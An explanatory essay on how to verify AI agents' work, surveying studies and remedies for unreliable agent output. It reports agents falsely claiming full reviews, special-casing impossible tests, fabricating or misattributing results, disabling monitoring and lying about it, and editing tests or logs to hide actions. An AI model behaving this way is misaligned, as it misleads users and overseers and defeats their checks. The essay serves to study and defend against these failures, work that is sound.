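A neighbour's account of the flood is useful because the neighbour had no part in making the photograph. Much of the evidence that comes with an AI agent's work lacks this independence. Suppose a maintainer asks an agent to fix a calendar function that fails in leap years. The agent writes the patch, the tests, the log of the test run and the explanation. If the tests cover only 2023, all four can be consistent even though the function still fails on 29 February.

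When people did this work, agreement between the documents was some evidence that they were genuine, because a forger had to invent each one and keep them all consistent. An agent can do that with almost no effort. Its training may also have rewarded it for passing checks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that developers train coding models mostly by rewarding code that passes a set of tests, and that on hard problems the best models tend to obtain the answer instead of working it out.

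### Work that agents report but did not do

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared each agent's final report with a record of what it had read. A file counted as read if the agent saw a single line that appeared nowhere else, and every model could hold all the files in its working memory. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files.

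Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had seen every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their readers knew that someone had to look further. More capable models within the Claude and GPT families were no more honest about incomplete reviews. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the problem, so the rates may be lower in everyday work.

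False reports are common in everyday work too. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. Of a separate set of claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent added code to create missing database tables and told the user that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run.

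The recipient bears the consequences of such mistakes. Sorting out a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' accounts of agent failures, found that 10.3% of cases involved an agent misreporting its own actions. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a monitoring tool from a program and then falsely told the user it had not. The company said this could be "benign" over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation.

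### Code written to fit the test

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures cheating without guessing at motives by giving agents tasks whose tests no correct program can pass. For the calendar function, the instructions might say that February 2024 has 29 days while one test expects 30. An agent can pass only by cheating, for example by adding a line that returns 30 for that month alone. Stronger models generally cheated more in these tests.

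Newer models follow that pattern less closely. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three Claude models on coding tasks from the same benchmark. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks, or 22%, while the larger Opus 5.5 passed 3% and the smaller Haiku 5.5 passed 2%. In every pass, the agent had written its code to fit the faulty test. Including some further runs, there were 55 such passes, and in 16 of them the agent wrote the special case into its first version, before it had run any tests.

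Agents can also build ordinary programs that fit the tests better than the user's needs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a description of a program and tests for its individual features, but held back tests that combined those features as a real user would. Every leading agent scored near the maximum on the visible tests, but agents did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Some of the gap may come from ordinary bugs that appear only when features interact, so the gap is less direct evidence of cheating than a pass on an impossible task.

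### Papers that do not match the experiments

Agents that write research papers have more opportunities to misreport because they also choose and run the experiments. For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), scientists connected with US national laboratories proposed 15 follow-ups to published or recent papers. Nine agents attempted each follow-up, with the original code and data, plenty of computing power and no time limit. An AI judge then compared all 135 resulting papers with the agents' code and logs.

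None of the papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. The judge found 90 papers that did not match their code, 85 with numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 with false claims of completed work. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed. A paper failed if it broke a single rule, so failing does not mean that the whole study was false.

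A producer's own check can go wrong, as it did for an agent called Claude Fable 5. The agent planned a series of experiments but left four of them out of the schedule. It then wrote a program to confirm that everything was finished, but the program checked against the schedule instead of the plan. As a result, the program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete and missed the four omitted experiments.

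The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the agent with the best score. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers again, and it passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had, so the exact number of failures depends on the judge. The researchers also traced a sample of 256 numbers from 18 papers to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in those files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. In one paper, a reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, and the closest match was a setting rather than a result.

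AI agents can fabricate whole studies when told to. In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), an agent based on GPT-5 wrote papers on AI without running any experiments. It invented the data and used tricks such as implausibly large improvements, selective comparisons and impressive-looking statistics. Three older OpenAI models reviewed the papers, using an acceptance threshold the researchers had set with 200 real conference submissions. The reviewers accepted 82% of the papers fabricated with the most successful approach.

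The AI reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still gave it a score high enough for acceptance. When asked to look for fabrication, they did barely better than random guessing. They had only the paper, so they could not check its numbers against any logs. Today's AI reviewers may do better, but the faking agent was also at a disadvantage, since it got no feedback from the reviewers and could not keep revising a paper until it passed.

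### Intent and the effects of training

In *BadScientist*, people intended the deception and the agent carried it out. Nobody asked for false claims in the other studies, and a false claim alone does not show that an agent was trying to deceive. An agent that copies a number from the wrong file has made the kind of mistake a tired researcher might make. An agent that follows a faulty test may be treating the test as the real requirement. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agents disclosed the special case in all 55 passes, which is evidence against a plan to hide it. But when nobody asked for a report, Sonnet and Opus did not mention the special case in any of their 52 passes.

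Training could produce false reports without any plan to deceive. A person or program that rates only the final report may give a higher score to "I reviewed all 80 files" than to "I reviewed 50 of the 80". Over many tasks, such ratings would teach a model to say it had finished even when it hadn't. Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI explained false claims by its older o3 model in a similar way. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48% of the runs where their review was incomplete.

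Another possibility is that the training tasks were too easy. If a model always finishes the work, it earns the same reward whether it has learned to report success only after finishing or to report success regardless, so training cannot favour one over the other. The difference appears only when the model is given a longer or more tedious task. Smyth and colleagues suggest both explanations but did not test them.

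A recipient doesn't have to settle the question of intent before checking, since a false log is equally misleading either way. The cause does affect which remedies will work. Ghosh added a single sentence to Sonnet's instructions and repeated the same 60 impossible tasks:

| Added sentence | Impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will check the session for cheating | 8 |
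| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

Sonnet still did about as well on tasks it could solve honestly. The most effective sentence did not mention any observer, so expecting to get caught is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Clearer instructions are a very easy remedy to apply, but this evidence comes from one model and one type of task. A model heavily rewarded in training for passing tests might ignore the instructions.

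### What repeated attempts do

A dishonest producer who tries repeatedly can beat a check that misses one fake in ten, and AI agents can make enough attempts to beat much better checks. If a check misses 2% of fakes, the probability that at least one of 50 independent attempts passes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.64.

| Attempts | Chance of a pass if the check misses 2% | Chance of a pass if it misses 0.2% |
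|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Making the check ten times better therefore gains little if agents become able to make ten times as many attempts. In practice, the attempts are rarely independent. If an agent keeps submitting much the same fake, 50 attempts may be no more likely to succeed than one. But if it finds a kind of fake that the check always misses, it can get through every time by using that kind.

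Training can teach a model to produce fakes that pass a particular check. Suppose a model attempts 100,000 tasks in training, fakes one in ten, and is rewarded whenever its output passes a check that misses 2% of fakes. It will be rewarded for 200 fakes, and training will make whatever those fakes have in common more likely. The finished model may then get a fake past the same check on its first attempt far more often than 2% of the time. A recipient should therefore avoid relying on a check that the developer used as a reward.

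Research that looks honest can also involve repeated attempts. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study, *InnovationEval*, in which agents ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result for each dataset, with little or no disclosure. Without the selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. If a method has no effect and its results vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 50 runs will look about 2.2 points better than average. The reader needs to know about the other 49 runs, even if every number in the log is real.

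The most direct remedy is to limit attempts, but the limit shouldn't be too strict if the check sometimes rejects honest work. Suppose the check wrongly rejects 10% of true reports at random. Allowing a second attempt reduces the share of true reports lost from 10% to 1%, while the share of fakes that pass rises from 2% to 4%. Further attempts help fakers much more than honest producers. The limit has to apply to the person or company behind the agents, because an operator with 50 agents would otherwise get 50 attempts.

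Lasting penalties can make each attempt unprofitable. Suppose a successful fake is worth 100, forgery is free and the check catches 98% of fakes. Under the earlier deterrence condition, a loss of just over 2 per caught fake is enough. This small penalty works only if the operator cannot escape it by opening a new account. An agent has no savings or career to lose, so the penalty has to fall on someone who can change its instructions or training, or stop using it.

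Neither remedy works if the agent can rehearse in private, but secret tests prevent this. A maintainer could publish the requirements and some example tests but keep other tests secret, as Zhao and colleagues did. The secret tests should cover only the published requirements, or honest producers will fail for reasons they could not have known. The maintainer also has to replace the secret tests from time to time, because every pass or rejection reveals something about them.

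### Which evidence holds up as agents improve

| Evidence | What it can establish | Effect of more capable agents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | What the agent says it did | False accounts become more convincing |
| Records that the agent cannot write to | Which commands ran, when, and what they returned | Little, unless the agent breaks into the recording system |
| Inspection by the recipient | Faults that a reader can recognise | Faults become harder to find unless inspectors improve too |
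| A rerun by an independent party | Whether the code or calculation gives the claimed result | Little, if the agent cannot predict or influence the rerun |

Asking an agent for its own account is still worthwhile, because the question takes one sentence and in Ghosh's study it revealed every special case. But those agents answered truthfully, and the reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied show that a recipient can't count on a truthful answer. The account is most useful as a guide to what to check.

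Records are stronger evidence if the agent cannot alter them. Ghosh had a separate system sign every action the agent took. In three runs, Sonnet changed a faulty test so that it would pass, ran it and then restored the original. The final files looked untouched, so only the signed record showed the change. In five of 40 other runs, the agent wrote a report saying that the tests passed before it had run them. It later corrected all five reports, so only the signed record showed that it had done this.

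A log that the agent can edit is much weaker evidence than one it cannot edit. Ghosh wrote a script that altered its own log and so hid two actions from a simple automated judge, but the signed record kept both. In a real case, agents using OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 while trying to game a test. METR found clear evidence of faked actions in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, according to Smyth and colleagues.

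Someone still has to interpret the record. Fixed rules applied to Ghosh's records caught only 27 of the 55 special cases, while a language model that read the records caught all 55. Even a complete record can't show that the data behind a result are real.

Inspection works better when the inspector can compare a report with records of the agent's actions. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra that checks each claim in a report against what the agent did earlier. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false or unsupported. The same model found only 60% when the researchers simply asked it to look for such claims. The AI reviewers in *BadScientist*, who saw no records, did much worse.

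The inspector has to check where a number came from, not just whether it appears somewhere. In the sample that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined, a simple search for the number accepted 87–95% of the misattributed results. Their program also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the files. Of 85 numbers it approved, people judged 78 to be traceable. But it approved only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest were traceable too. A journal could use the program to reduce a referee's work, but should not treat a missing approval as a sign of fraud.

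An independent rerun does not rely on the agent's description of what happened, so a better-written description cannot change the result. For the calendar function, a maintainer could take a clean copy of the program, apply the patch and try 29 February. The maintainer must not use the agent's own tests or a computer the agent set up, because either could carry the original mistake into the rerun. Rerunning work also takes longer than reading a log, especially if the original experiment took weeks.

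### Letting a weaker judge check a stronger producer

Some outputs will be too complicated for the recipient to inspect or rerun. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Training rewards the winning system, in the hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend.

Suppose an agent argues that a program never leaks a password. It gives ten reasons, each of which rests on ten smaller claims, each of which rests on ten sections of code. A judge would have to read 1,000 sections to check everything. In a debate, the opponent picks the reason it thinks is false, then one of the ten claims beneath it, then one section of code. The judge reads only that section. In theory, with perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle a far larger class of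 problems this way than by reading a single written argument.

Debate has helped judges in experiments where the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about stories that the judges had not read. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed which quotations were real. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried a wider range of tasks. Debate again helped when only the debaters had the text, but the results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable.

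Prover–verifier games train the producer to write answers that a weaker system can check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested one in 2024 with school mathematics problems:

1. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
2. A larger model, the prover, learned to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. In the sneaky role, it earned rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.
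3. The verifier trained again on both kinds of solution, and the process repeated.

The verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful solutions, although nobody had trained the prover on their judgements. But they became worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the training also made the prover better at deceiving people. Unlike Lean's kernel, a trained verifier can accept a false argument. The method also needs training problems with known answers, which are available in school mathematics but not in new research.

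The main objection to both methods is that a false argument may have a flaw that is too hard to find. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020, after experiments with people as debaters. If an argument has 1,000 steps and each independently looks 99.9% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). An honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say which step is wrong. Whichever step it challenges will probably look fine to the judge. The judge could reject every argument of this kind, but would then reject correct ones too.

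A verifier in a prover–verifier game has the same difficulty, because it can learn to recognise only flaws it can find. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution for debate in 2025, in which the opponent estimates how likely each step is to be true instead of having to find the exact flaw. They proved that an honest debater can then win with about as much computation as a dishonest one. The proof assumes that the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in these estimates, which may not hold for many long arguments.

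The judge of a debate also needs facts that neither debater can invent. In Khan's experiment, the judge could rely on the quotations because software checked them against the story. If two agents disagree about whether a laboratory tested 200 patients, the judge needs a similar way to check, such as the hospital's own records.
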